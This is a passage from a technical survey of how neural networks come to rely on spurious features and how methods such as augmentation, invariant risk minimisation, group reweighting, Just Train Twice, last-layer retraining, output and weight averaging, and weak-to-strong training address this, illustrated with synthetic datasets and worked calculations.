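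The theorem does not rule out that the network would eventually learn the rare features with longer training, although little gradient remains once it has fitted every example. A bigger limitation is the assumption that the transformation turns one feature exactly into another. Flipping a picture turns a left-facing cow into a right-facing one, but no simple operation turns a car's wheels into its headlights.

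Nonlinear networks need this help more than linear classifiers do. A linear classifier that averages the training examples, each multiplied by its label, learns a feature if ρₖ exceeds s²/√(nd), where d is the number of coordinates per patch. With a million coordinates, this threshold is about 0.08% in the example, compared with 12.5% for the network. However, small traces across many patches can mislead a linear classifier but not the network, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's model.

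### Tests on images and small synthetic inputs

Shen and colleagues tested the idea on a spurious feature by adding a row of random pixels to CIFAR-10 pictures of cats and dogs. The row was always in the upper half for cats and in the lower half for dogs. They then moved it up or down at random by at most two pixels in each pass through the data, without changing the rest of the picture. Accuracy on test images without the row improved, even when the row's possible positions for cats and dogs did not overlap.

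The row's position therefore still identified the class perfectly whenever the row was present. A likely reason for the improvement is that each exact position occurred only about a fifth as often, so the network had to learn several weaker patterns instead of a single strong one. Ordinary random cropping sometimes worked even better, possibly because it also shifts useful features.

In a second experiment, training on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images plus one fixed altered copy of each gave nearly the same accuracy as training on 50,000 different images. Shen and colleagues argue that one copy per image is too few to teach the network to ignore shifts in general. Their argument is suggestive but not conclusive, since the network still sees 25,000 pairs of an image and its altered copy.

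Adding data can reduce accuracy if the new examples all contain the same feature. In one synthetic task, the signal could appear at any of 15 positions. Adding examples with the signal always at position 3 lowered accuracy on a balanced test set or left it unchanged, unless the noise was very large. This happened even with a convolutional network, which one might expect to transfer what it learned at one position to the others.

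### Counterexamples to a shortcut

Another form of augmentation adds counterexamples, in which a spurious feature points to the wrong label. Jha and colleagues tested whether these teach a model the core feature or only discourage it from using the shortcut. In their ten-symbol sequences, the spurious feature is the presence of the symbol 2. They tried four core features, listed here from easiest to hardest to extract:

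1. The symbol 1 appears somewhere.
2. The first two symbols are the same.
3. The first and last symbols are the same.
4. Any two neighbouring symbols are the same.

The original training set had 100,000 sequences with both the core and shortcut features, labelled 1, and 100,000 with neither, labelled 0. Jha and colleagues added up to 100,000 sequences with only the shortcut feature, labelled 0, and up to 100,000 with only the core feature, labelled 1. They call these "weak-only" and "strong-only" sequences, respectively. In total, they trained 1,191 small recurrent networks.

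The two kinds of counterexample rule out different mistakes.

| Counterexamples added | Rules for predicting label 1 that still fit the data |
| --- | --- |
| None | Core feature present; 2 present; both present; either present |
| Shortcut-only | Core feature present; both present |
| Core-only | Core feature present; either present |
| Both kinds | Core feature present |

Shortcut-only examples therefore contain no information about what to predict when the core feature appears without a 2. In a regression over all the runs, adding them improved accuracy on shortcut-only test sequences but had no significant effect on core-only ones.

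Examples that contain only the shortcut are usually easier to produce than examples that contain only the intended feature. In natural language inference, for instance, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and it may rely on how many words they share. Templates can easily produce pairs such as "man bites dog" and "dog bites man", which share every word but mean different things. Writing pairs in which one sentence follows from the other without shared words probably takes human effort.

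A small number of counterexamples can lead a network to replace one bad rule with another. With up to about 2,000 core-only examples, or 1% of the original training set, accuracy rose on core-only test sequences but stayed flat or fell on sequences with neither feature. The networks predicted label 1 more often when the 2 was absent, whether or not the core feature was present. Jha and colleagues interpret this as a shift from "no 2 means label 0" towards "no 2 means label 1".

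The symbol 2 alone can't explain this shift. With 2,000 core-only examples, only about 2% of the training sequences without a 2 have label 1, so a network that used only this symbol should still predict 0. The network must also be using some other pattern to fit the new examples. Jha and colleagues suggest that it may learn particular pairs of symbols. For example, if the core feature is a repeated neighbour, the network can memorise that "17 17" means label 1 without learning what repetition is. The memorised pairs don't help on the test sequences, which use different symbols.

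With more core-only examples, accuracy rose on all four kinds of test sequence, which means the networks had begun to use the core feature. The number of counterexamples needed depended on the core feature. When it was the symbol 1, the networks learned the right rule with only one shortcut-only example for every 10,000 examples with both features. When it was a repeated neighbour, equal numbers of shortcut-only examples and examples with both features were not enough. The networks stopped relying on the 2 but made little use of the repetition, unless there were also many core-only examples.

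Counterexamples make the shortcut less reliable, but they do not make the core feature easier to extract. If that feature is hard to extract, the network may memorise the counterexamples before it learns the feature. The experiments used one small architecture and only one feature of each kind, so they do not show how many counterexamples a large pretrained language model would need. They also can't show whether the proportion of counterexamples (1%) or their number (2,000) is what matters, because the original training set was always the same size.

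### Generating images for slowly learned examples

Adding counterexamples requires knowing what the shortcut is. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Targeted Diffusion Augmentation (TADA), which instead looks for examples that the network learns slowly and generates new images only for those.

Their theory uses a two-layer convolutional network with a cubic activation. Each example contains a patch of Gaussian noise and either a strong or a weak feature, and both features always indicate the correct label. Repeating the examples that contain the weak feature would be the simplest way to promote it, but this also repeats their noise.

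Suppose 300 of 1,000 examples contain the weak feature. We can include each of those 300 five times, or include each once and generate four more versions of it with the same feature but new noise.

| | Original data | Repeated examples | Generated versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total examples | 1,000 | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| Share with the weak feature | 30% | 68% | 68% |
| Share with one particular noise vector from a weak-feature example | 0.10% | 0.23% | 0.05% |
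| Weak-feature share divided by noise share | 300 | 300 | 1,500 |

Generating new versions of images helps a network learn the weak feature relative to both the strong feature and the noise, while repeating images helps only relative to the strong feature. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, early in training, the two methods promote the features equally, but repeating examples k times makes the gradient along their noise k times as large as generating new versions does. Generation keeps its advantage even if the generated images are somewhat noisier than the originals. The method is meant to imitate SAM, which the paper shows also slows noise memorisation early in training.

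They also prove that repetition can make the gradients of small random batches more variable, which slows training. This effect is probably minor. With their batch size of 128 and 30% of the 50,000 training images repeated five times, the extra term in their bound is about 0.3%.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network on the original data for a few passes.
2. Within each class, divide the images into two clusters according to the network's outputs, and select the cluster with the higher average loss.
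3. Add noise to each selected image, then use a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, to turn it into a similar but new image. A text prompt names the class.
4. Add the new images to the original data and train the network again.

The table gives ResNet18 test errors on CIFAR-10, where the method selects about 30% of the images. Without augmentation, the error was 5.07%.

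| Copies of each selected image, including the original | Repeated | Generated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.79% | 4.57% |
| 3 | 5.01% | 4.52% |
| 4 | 5.04% | 4.45% |
| 5 | 4.98% | 4.42% |

The fairest comparison is between the two columns, because larger datasets also mean more training steps. Repeating images more than once lost most of the benefit, as the theory predicts, but generating more images kept helping. On TinyImageNet with SAM, the method lowered the error by 2.8 points. The gain was larger for ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, whose CIFAR-10 error fell from 37.3% to 27.4%. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, generating one image for each selected example also worked better than generating one for every example or for an equal number of random examples.

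The selection matters even without a diffusion model. Adding copies of only the selected images, altered by TrivialAugment (a standard set of random image changes), lowered the CIFAR-10 error to 4.26%, while adding altered copies of all the images lowered it to 4.48%. Choosing images by clustering also worked better (4.42% error with five copies) than choosing those with the highest loss (4.77%) or those that the network misclassified (4.87%).

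Error was lowest when the generated images differed moderately from the originals. With two copies, it was 4.94% after 10 denoising steps, 4.56% after 50 and 4.99% after 100. This fits the theory, since too few steps preserve the original noise and too many may destroy the feature.

Nguyen and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary test images, so these tests do not show that the method helps under distribution shift. In a dataset with a shortcut, the slowly learned examples may well be the minority group, in which case generating more of them should help. But the method also selects examples that are learned slowly for other reasons, such as a wrong label, and a generated image can preserve a spurious background as faithfully as the object.

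### Learning the weak feature without labels

Self-supervised training uses augmentation without labels. A network receives two altered versions of the same image and learns to give them similar representations. Contrastive methods also push the representations of different images apart. Non-contrastive methods omit this step, so a network can minimise the loss by giving every image the same representation. Normalising the outputs prevents this, but all the outputs can still respond to the same feature, a failure called dimensional collapse.

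In practice, adding a prediction head prevents the collapse. This is a small trainable layer that predicts the representation of one version from that of the other. Its success is puzzling, because the head could copy its input and leave the problem unchanged. Wen and Li explain why the head works using their data model with one strong and one weak feature.

Each example contains one of the two features in several patches and independent noise in the others. The augmentation randomly divides the patches into two halves. Both halves usually contain the feature, but they never share noise, so the network can match their representations only by using the features.

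In the main theorem, the network has two filters with outputs f₁ and f₂. For the second filter, the head outputs the prediction f₂ + e·f₁ on one half, where e starts at zero, and the target is f₂ on the other half. Training normalises the prediction and the target to a fixed variance and sends no gradient through the target (stop-gradient). The first filter has a corresponding prediction and target.

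Learning then has four phases.

1. One filter, say the first, happens to start with a better response to the strong feature and learns it. The second filter has hardly changed.
2. The head increases the size of e, so the second prediction borrows the strong feature from the first filter. Wen and Li call this the substitution effect.
3. The second filter now learns the weak feature faster than the strong one. This is the acceleration effect.
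4. Once the filters have learned both features, e returns to zero.

The acceleration comes from the normalisation, which largely cancels any further increase in a feature that already makes up most of the prediction. Suppose the second filter responds with 0.3 to the strong feature and 0.1 to the weak one, and noise adds 1 to the variance. Without borrowing, the gradient for the strong response is three times as large as the gradient for the weak one. If the head adds 3 to the strong response, the gradient for the weak response becomes four times as large as that for the strong one.

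This simplified calculation does not account for how changing the filter's weights affects its response to the strong feature more than its response to the weak one. Wen and Li prove that the borrowed response becomes large enough to overcome the strong feature's advantage. They also show that stop-gradient is necessary because, without it, the target would change to match the borrowed strong feature, and the second filter would learn that feature too.

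With the head, the two filters learn different features and their outputs are almost uncorrelated, whereas without it both learn the strong feature. This remains true with more filters, as long as their number is well below the ratio of the features' sizes. Both solutions reach the lowest possible loss, so one cannot tell from the loss whether the network has learned the weak feature.

Wen and Li tested parts of this account with ResNet-18 networks on the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. A head that initially copied its input exactly, with only the connections between different outputs trainable, worked about as well as standard heads. It worked much worse when it was fixed to copy its input throughout training. The trainable connections grew and then shrank on all three datasets, as the theory predicts, but they returned to zero only in some experiments.

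This pattern does not show that the head was borrowing strong features, because photographs have no known feature vectors to measure. The method also cannot distinguish core features from spurious ones. If a background appears in both versions of an image, the network can learn it just as it learns the object, and only a classifier trained later with labels can determine which to use.

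## Which training methods reduce reliance on spurious features?

Several training methods aim to stop a network from relying on whichever feature fits the training set most easily. Each method depends on an assumption about how the data vary or what the network has learned, and synthetic data let us test that assumption directly.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) assumes that a spurious correlation varies in strength between data sources, while the core feature predicts the label in the same way in all of them. For example, green pasture might appear in 80% of cow photographs from one country and 90% from another. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) calls these sources environments. The method requires each training example to be labelled with its environment.

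The first example in "Invariant Risk Minimization" predicts a number Y from its cause X₁ and its effect X₂. Y is X₁ plus noise, and X₂ is Y plus more noise. X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance σ², which differs between environments, while the noise added to X₂ has variance 1. When σ² is 10, the best linear prediction gives X₁ a weight of 0.09 and X₂ a weight of 0.91. When σ² is 20, the weights are 0.05 and 0.95. If the prediction uses only X₁, the best weight is 1 in both environments. Giving one environment more influence in training does not produce this predictor, because every mixture of the two still gives X₂ a weight above 0.9.

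The aim of IRM is therefore a representation of the input for which one final classifier is optimal in every environment. This condition is hard to impose exactly, so the practical version, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty. It minimises the sum over environments of

Rₑ(Φ) + λ·(dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw)², with the derivative taken at w = 1.

Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, Φ is the classifier's output, w is a single number that multiplies that output, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero only if scaling all the outputs up or down would not lower the loss in any environment.

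Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST, which has two training environments and one test environment. They made each image in three steps:

1. Give the image the label 0 if it shows a digit from 0 to 4, and 1 if it shows a digit from 5 to 9.
2. Reverse this label with probability 25%.
3. Colour the digit red or green. The colour matches the final label with probability 80% in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

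The digit's shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment. Its colour does so 85% of the time in training, if the two training environments are equally large, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

If a classifier uses only colour and outputs a for one colour and −a for the other, the derivative in the penalty is a·(1/(1 + e^(−a)) − q), where q is the colour's reliability. This is zero at a = 1.39 in the 80% environment and at a = 2.20 in the 90% environment, so only a = 0 avoids the penalty in both. For a classifier that uses only shape, a = 1.10 is optimal in every environment.

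The penalty is small, though. The colour classifier that best fits the pooled training data has derivatives of only 0.087 and −0.087, and its total loss is 0.28 lower than that of the shape classifier, so λ must exceed about 19 for the shape classifier to score better on the full objective.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
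| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

IRM removed most of the reliance on colour, but its test accuracy was still six points below that of a network given no colour information.

The result depends on the design of the environments. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used another coloured version of MNIST with two colours per label. In one test, the two colours of each label appeared in a ratio of 60 to 40 in one environment and 40 to 60 in the other. IRM did no better than ordinary training, while a greyscale baseline worked perfectly. IRM's failure is unsurprising if the labels shared no colours, because colour would then identify the label equally well in both environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also tested a version with colour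 as the core feature and shape as the spurious one, and found the failures of IRMv1 easier to see there.

### How many environments does IRM need?

Colored MNIST has two training environments but only one spurious feature. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, show why the numbers of environments and spurious features matter. In their data model, the label y is 1 or −1. The core features follow a normal distribution centred at y times a fixed vector, and the spurious features follow one centred at y times a vector that depends on the environment. The network's input is a function of all these features. The analysis assumes unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the objective, not a small sample.

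Suppose there are one core feature and two spurious features, all with variance 1, and that the labels are equally common. The core feature is centred at the label y, so its sign matches y 84% of the time. The table gives the centres of the spurious features.

| Environment | First spurious feature | Second spurious feature | Best weight on their sum | Accuracy of the sum's sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
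| Training 1 | 1.5y | 0.5y | 2 | 92% |
| Training 2 | 0.5y | 1.5y | 2 | 92% |
| Test | −1.5y | −0.5y | −2 | 8% |

The sum of the two spurious features has a stable relation to the label in both training environments, although neither feature does on its own. A classifier that uses only the sum therefore meets IRM's condition, and it has a lower training error than one that uses the core feature. A third training environment with centres y and −0.5y would rule this classifier out, because the best weight on the sum would be 0.5 there.

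Rosenfeld and colleagues prove how many environments IRM needs to ignore spurious features when the network observes a linear function of the features. With d spurious features and more than d environments, the IRM solution ignores all the spurious features, except in degenerate cases. With d or fewer environments whose centres are linearly independent, the solution uses some of them. Photographs probably vary in far more ways than there are environments available for training.

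When the observed function may be nonlinear, even many training environments can be too few. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that uses only the core features wherever the spurious features look as they did in training, and behaves like an ordinarily trained classifier everywhere else. With 100 spurious features of variance 1, one version differs from the ideal classifier on at most about four in a million training inputs, so its penalty is nearly zero. In a new environment far enough from the training environments, it makes the same predictions as an ordinarily trained classifier on almost every input. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, its error can exceed 95%.

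The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. Training seems unlikely to produce a function that switches rules at the edge of the training data. Still, a low penalty does not prove that a network relies on the core features. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to several alternatives to IRM, including one that penalises differences in loss between environments.

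### Giving the exceptions more weight

On Colored MNIST, changing the balance between environments can't make colour uninformative, because colour is at least 80% reliable in every mixture. Group reweighting can, because it groups examples by both label and spurious feature and gives each group equal total weight. The related method of group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the average loss of the worst-performing group. Both methods need a record of every training example's spurious feature.

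In the three-part dataset, weighting the two groups equally gives the 50 minority examples as much total influence as the 450 majority examples, so the two groups' gradients for the spurious feature's weight cancel exactly. After one full-batch step from zero, the core feature contributes 0.125 to the output, the spurious feature contributes nothing, and noise typically adds or subtracts 0.04. Accuracy on new examples is above 99% in both groups, whereas the unweighted classifier misclassified the minority.

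This success does not last, because with long training the classifier memorises the minority examples whether or not they get extra weight. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) likewise notes that group DRO can overfit small groups and needs strong regularisation.

Another option, which doesn't require group labels, is to balance the classes instead of the groups. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites evidence that this can also improve accuracy on the worst group. Class balancing would change nothing in the three-part dataset, where the classes are already equally common.

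Just Train Twice (JTT) avoids recording the spurious feature for the whole training set. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) assume that a network fits the examples with an easy shortcut first, so that its early mistakes identify the minority. The method has two stages:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way for a limited number of steps, and list the training examples that it misclassifies.
2. Train a new network on a dataset that contains each listed example several times and every other example once.

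In the three-part dataset, the classifier misclassifies exactly the 50 minority examples after one training step, so including each of them nine times balances the groups. If the first stage continues until the classifier has memorised the whole dataset, there are no misclassified examples left to copy. With 20 copies of each minority example, the spurious feature points to the wrong label in 69% of the enlarged dataset, and the second classifier learns the shortcut in reverse. After one step of training this second classifier, the spurious feature contributes 1.7 in the wrong direction on majority examples, compared with 0.125 from the core feature.

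Liu and colleagues therefore choose JTT's settings using a small validation set with known groups, and they found this set essential. Across two image datasets and two text datasets, JTT raised accuracy on the worst group by an average of 16.2 points over ordinary training, but lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. It closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO in worst-group accuracy. It also did much better than a method that continually updates which training examples have the highest loss and trains on those.

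The XOR model of LaBonte and Muthukumar supports JTT's assumption. The shortcut dominates early in training, so the first stage would list nearly all the minority examples. If the list is complete, there is good reason to expect the second stage to work too. With a minority share of 1%, 99 copies of each minority example would make the shortcut uninformative, and earlier theory shows that this kind of network can learn XOR from such data. However, that theory assumes new examples at every step, whereas JTT repeats the same few examples, which the network could memorise.

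Wrong labels also weaken the assumption. Suppose 5% of the labels in the three-part dataset are wrong and the features follow the true label. A classifier that uses only the shortcut then misclassifies about 70 training examples, and about a third of these are majority examples with wrong labels. Listing each of the 70 six times balances the shortcut, but it also lowers the core feature's apparent reliability from 95% to about 84%.

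Neither JTT nor group reweighting can help if the shortcut has no exceptions, as in the main slab datasets, because there is no minority group to give more weight to.

### Retraining the last layer

Giving more weight to training examples that break the spurious correlation changes what the whole network learns. Deep Feature Reweighting instead keeps the hidden layers of a trained network and fits only a new last layer, using data in which the spurious feature does not predict the label. Kirichenko and colleagues introduced the method in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). It assumes that the hidden layers already represent the core feature and that the old last layer only gave it too little weight.

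Retraining the last layer can work only if the network has learned the core feature and kept it separate from the shortcut. For example, the classifier trained for one unweighted step on the three-part dataset outputs 3.6s + 0.125y, plus a little noise. If one hidden unit carries 3.6s and another carries 0.125y, a new last layer can ignore the shortcut and classify nearly every example correctly. If a single unit carries the sum, the last layer can only rescale it, and every prediction still follows s or its opposite.

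The synthetic models differ on whether this happens.

| Synthetic model | Does the network learn the shortcut first? | Do the hidden layers represent the core feature? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XOR, minority share approaching zero | Yes | Barely, when training reaches the point covered by the theorem |
| XOR, constant minority share | Yes | Eventually, in separate units, according to simulations |
| Slabs, no exceptions | Yes | Barely, if the slabs are the core feature |
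| MNIST with an added pixel | It depends on the optimiser and brightness | Yes |
| Feature contamination | There is no shortcut | Yes, but mixed with the background |

The 2026 results of LaBonte and Muthukumar therefore support the assumption behind JTT more clearly than the one behind last-layer retraining. A new last layer would have few useful units other than the shortcut ones when exceptions to the shortcut are very rare, but it could ignore the shortcut units and use the others when exceptions are more common.

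Feature contamination is harder to fix. In the two-unit example, no choice of output weights can recover the label once the shifted background has switched off both units.

The examples used to fit the new last layer also matter. If the network has memorised its minority training examples, their hidden representations make the old features look more useful than they are. Nguyen therefore trains the hidden layers on one part of the data and refits the classifier on another. On image and text tasks, this generally compared well with group DRO and JTT, including when only the validation set had group labels.

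### Averaging over different spurious features

The methods described so far try to make a network rely on the core feature. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* that using more spurious features can also help, provided the features differ from one another.

Suppose the training images show black dogs on a floor, cows with dotted fur on grass, and brown camels on sand. One network uses the animal's shape and the background, and another uses its shape and fur. Both are then tested on a brown dog on grass.

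| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network using background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Network using fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each network gives a different wrong class its highest output, but both also give "dog" a high output, so the average of their outputs is highest for "dog". This requires at least three classes. With only two, if both networks give the wrong class the higher output, so does their average.

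Lin and colleagues' data model has three classes and many perpendicular features of equal length. Every spurious feature matches the class in training. After the shift, each one independently takes a random class with probability p, so it indicates any particular wrong class with probability p/3. The classifier in effect counts one vote per feature.

For example, let p be 0.9, and let each of two networks use two core features and three spurious ones, with none in common. The core features always give the right class two votes. A single network fails if all three spurious features point to the same wrong class, and it has to guess if two point to one wrong class and the third to the other. Its accuracy is 86.5%. The average of the two networks has four core votes and six spurious ones, so it usually takes five or six matching errors to outvote the right class. Its accuracy is 97.3%. (A formula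 printed in the paper would give 91.9% for the single network, but a direct count and the paper's own simulation agree on about 86.5%.)

The gain depends on the spurious features failing independently. If one event changed all of them to the same random class, the single networks and their average would be right only 40% of the time. This could happen if animals photographed in a new country had both different backgrounds and different fur.

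Three other conditions can weaken or remove the gain:

- **The networks share their spurious features.** Averaging then adds no new evidence.
- **One network is much weaker.** If it has learned no core features and the other has learned five, the average can be worse than the better network alone.
- **One network is much more confident.** If the outputs of the network using fur were three times as large, the averages in the example would be 0.8 for dog, 0.3 for cow and 0.9 for camel, which is wrong.

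Lin and colleagues tested the role of shared features by putting 32 colour patches around handwritten digits. In MultiColorMNIST, each patch is a separate spurious feature, while in SingleColorMNIST all 32 patches have the same colour. Both datasets have ten classes. The table shows accuracy after the shift.

| Chance that a colour becomes random | MultiColor, 1 network | MultiColor, 2 networks | MultiColor, 16 networks | SingleColor, 1 network | SingleColor, 16 networks |
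| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 71.7% | 78.9% | 86.8% | 37.4% | 37.4% |
| 80% | 49.3% | 56.0% | 64.9% | 27.9% | 27.8% |
| 90% | 26.7% | 29.9% | 34.5% | 19.3% | 19.2% |

Averaging helped only when there were different colours to learn. The SingleColor results also show that the networks made little use of the digits. A random colour still matches the correct class one time in ten, so a classifier that uses colour alone should score 37%, 28% and 19%, almost exactly what these networks scored. The gain on MultiColorMNIST could therefore come largely from combining colours that are each still somewhat informative, with little help from the digits. The gain would shrink if the colours became completely random, and averaging could be harmful if the colours systematically indicated the wrong class.

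Lin and colleagues also studied averaging two networks' weights instead of their outputs. In their model, averaging weights makes a feature that both networks use count four times as much as a feature that only one uses, while averaging outputs makes it count twice as much. Weight averaging can therefore do better when the shared features are mostly core ones. In one calculated case with four shared core features and one shared spurious feature, weight averaging was 99.2% accurate and output averaging was 98.3% accurate.

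One method, tested on real images, averages CLIP's weights from before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The table gives average accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet.

| Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 58.1% |
| CLIP after fine-tuning | 53.8% |
| Average of the two | 63.0% |
| Average, with training that reduces overconfidence | 64.9% |

The average was right on many images that both original models got wrong, as the theory predicts. The fine-tuned model was also badly overconfident. On one shifted dataset, its accuracy was 37% but its average confidence was above 70%. The training changes that reduced this overconfidence also made the fine-tuned model more accurate, so they do not isolate the effect of confidence. But shrinking the ordinary fine-tuned model's weights before averaging gave nearly the same improvement, which suggests that the imbalance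 in confidence was a real cause. The evidence that the two models use different spurious features is weaker, because it comes from heat maps of photographs in which no one has defined the features.

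## Can a student learn features that its weaker teacher missed?

Most of the training methods above rely on correct labels, but sometimes the only available labels come from a model less capable than the one being trained. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a student trained on such labels becomes more accurate than the teacher that produced them. ("Weak" and "strong" describe the models here, not the features.) An ensemble can pass on features that its student would not have learned alone. A weaker teacher has no extra features to pass on, so the student's advantage has to come from the training inputs or from what it learned beforehand.

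### A stand-in for human supervision

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced this setting to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Developers commonly train language models by rewarding answers that people rate highly, which works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a system wrote a million lines of complicated code, its supervisors might be unable to judge whether the code was safe to run. They would also have no correct labels for measuring the effect of their mistakes.

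Burns and colleagues therefore replaced the human supervisor with a small language model and the more capable system with a large one, on tasks whose correct answers they knew. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train the small model on correct labels, then use it to label new examples.
2. Train the large model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, as an estimate of the best it could do.

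"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports how much the student closes the performance gap between its teacher and a copy of the student trained on correct labels. If the teacher is 60% accurate, the student 70% and the copy 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. When a model at the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4 on standard language tasks, the student typically recovered about half. With an extra loss term that encouraged confident predictions, it recovered nearly 80%. Results were much poorer when the student had to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

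Burns and colleagues expected some success because a large pretrained model should already represent the relevant concepts, so the labels only have to elicit them. But a student might also learn new concepts from imperfect labels, and synthetic data can show how.

### Examples that contain both patterns

Suppose a teacher can recognise dogs by their faces but not by their tails. It labels a photograph correctly if the face is visible, and guesses if only the tail is visible. Some of the correctly labelled photographs also show the tail, so a student trained on them can learn what a dog's tail looks like. The student can then recognise dogs in photographs that show only the tail, where its teacher has to guess.

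Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, divide the data into examples that contain only an easy pattern, only a hard pattern, or both (overlapping examples). The teacher can use the easy pattern but not the hard one. In their account, how well the student can learn the hard pattern depends on the number of overlapping examples, not on the total size of the training set.

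A student can learn a hard pattern that its teacher missed from examples that also contain an easy pattern, because the teacher labels those examples correctly. Suppose 40% of the examples are easy-only, 30% are hard-only and 30% contain both patterns, and the hard pattern, when present, is a single coordinate equal to the true label y. After one gradient step from zero, a linear student gives this coordinate a weight of half the average of the teacher's label times the coordinate. The overlapping examples contribute 0.3 to that average. The hard-only examples contribute nothing, since the teacher's guesses are right as often as wrong. The weight is therefore 0.15, compared with 0.30 for a student trained on correct labels, so the guesses slow the learning of the hard pattern but do not reverse it.

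Shin and colleagues tested the account on a Gaussian mixture with 20 easy and 20 hard coordinates. The teacher and student were both logistic regressions, but the teacher received zeros in place of the hard coordinates. They began with 100 easy-only and 100 hard-only examples and added overlapping examples five at a time. They trained the student on the overlapping examples alone, using the teacher's labels, and then tested it on each kind of example.

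| Test examples | Student with few overlapping examples | Student with many overlapping examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy-only | Worse than the teacher | Close to the teacher |
| Hard-only | Little better than guessing | Much better than the teacher, which guesses |
| Overlapping | Worse than the teacher | Better than the teacher |

Shin and colleagues attribute the poor start to wrong labels. A shortage of data probably contributed too, since a handful of examples cannot determine 40 weights. In control experiments, they trained students on either easy-only or hard-only examples. Adding more of either did not improve performance on hard-only test examples, because the easy-only examples did not contain the hard pattern and the hard-only examples had unreliable labels.

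Overlap is not always enough. In the slab data of Shah and colleagues, every training example contained both simple and complex features, but the networks used only the simplest one. The Gaussian mixture avoids this problem because the two patterns are equally simple for the student. The hard pattern is hard only for the teacher, which never receives it. Even so, when 30% or more of the student's supposedly overlapping examples contained only the easy pattern, the student relied too much on that pattern and its accuracy fell.

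Shin and colleagues used a small language model, Qwen1.5 0.5B, to teach the much larger Llama 3 8B on 19 datasets. Real examples aren't marked as containing the easy pattern, the hard pattern or both, so the researchers estimated this in two steps. They first classed examples as hard-only if the teacher had low confidence in the label it gave them. They then classed the remaining examples as overlapping if their internal representations resembled those of the hard-only examples. Students generally became more accurate as the share of overlapping examples in a fixed-size training set increased, though on some datasets they stayed close to the teacher's accuracy or below it.

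This is weaker evidence than the Gaussian experiment. Increasing the share of overlapping examples also removes examples on which the teacher had low confidence, so the labels probably become more accurate. More accurate labels could explain part of the improvement, regardless of the hard pattern.

Shin and colleagues also prove a bound on the student's error on hard-only examples. The bound assumes that the student gives similar inputs the same label, and that enough correctly labelled overlapping examples resemble the hard-only examples that the teacher got wrong. Such a student cannot be right on the overlapping examples and also copy all of the teacher's errors on the hard-only ones. The proof does not show that gradient descent would find such a student.

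### Why a linear teacher has to guess

*From Linear to Nonlinear* derives the effect from gradient descent. The teacher is a linear convolutional network, and the student is a two-layer ReLU network that starts from small random weights. Each input has three patches in random order, two with signals and one with Gaussian noise. The easy and hard signals are each a fixed vector per class, but the hard vector ν has a random sign, so it appears as ν or −ν. Easy-only examples have two easy patches, hard-only examples have two hard patches, and overlapping examples have one of each.

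The teacher multiplies every patch by the same weight vector and adds the results. On a hard-only example, there are two cases:

- If the two hard patches have opposite signs, they cancel. The output then depends only on the noise, which is equally likely to push it either way.
- If the patches have the same sign, reversing the signs of both patches and of the noise gives another equally likely input from the same class. It also reverses the teacher's output, so the teacher is right on exactly one of the two inputs.

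The teacher is therefore right half the time on hard-only examples, regardless of its weights or how much data it has. In the Gaussian mixture, by contrast, the experimenters had to withhold the hard coordinates from the teacher.

The student can use one filter for ν and another for −ν, and two filters per class are enough to classify every example correctly. Among 100 examples with the shares above, the 30 overlapping examples contain 30 hard patches, nearly all with correct labels. The 30 hard-only examples contain 60 hard patches, about half with correct labels. The student therefore receives about 60 hard patches with the correct label and 30 with the wrong one, so the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones early in training.

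Whether this is enough depends on the noise. Suppose the student has n training examples, a share p of which are overlapping, and the noise has standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. When data are scarce, the outcome depends on

n·p²·‖ν‖⁴/(σ⁴d).

This is Kou and colleagues' threshold for benign overfitting, multiplied by the square of the overlapping share. If it is above a constant, the student's test error is close to zero. If it is below a smaller constant, the student's error on hard-only examples is at least 12%. The student fits all of the teacher's labels in both cases.

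The simulation used 2,000 coordinates, a hard signal of length 0.35, noise of standard deviation 0.1 and the shares above. Because hard-only examples make up 30% of the data, no linear teacher can be much more than 85% accurate. The trained teacher reached 85.1%.

| Student's training examples | n·p²·‖ν‖⁴/(σ⁴d) | Student's test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75 | 0.5 | Close to the teacher's |
| 2,000 | 14 | Rises above the teacher's |
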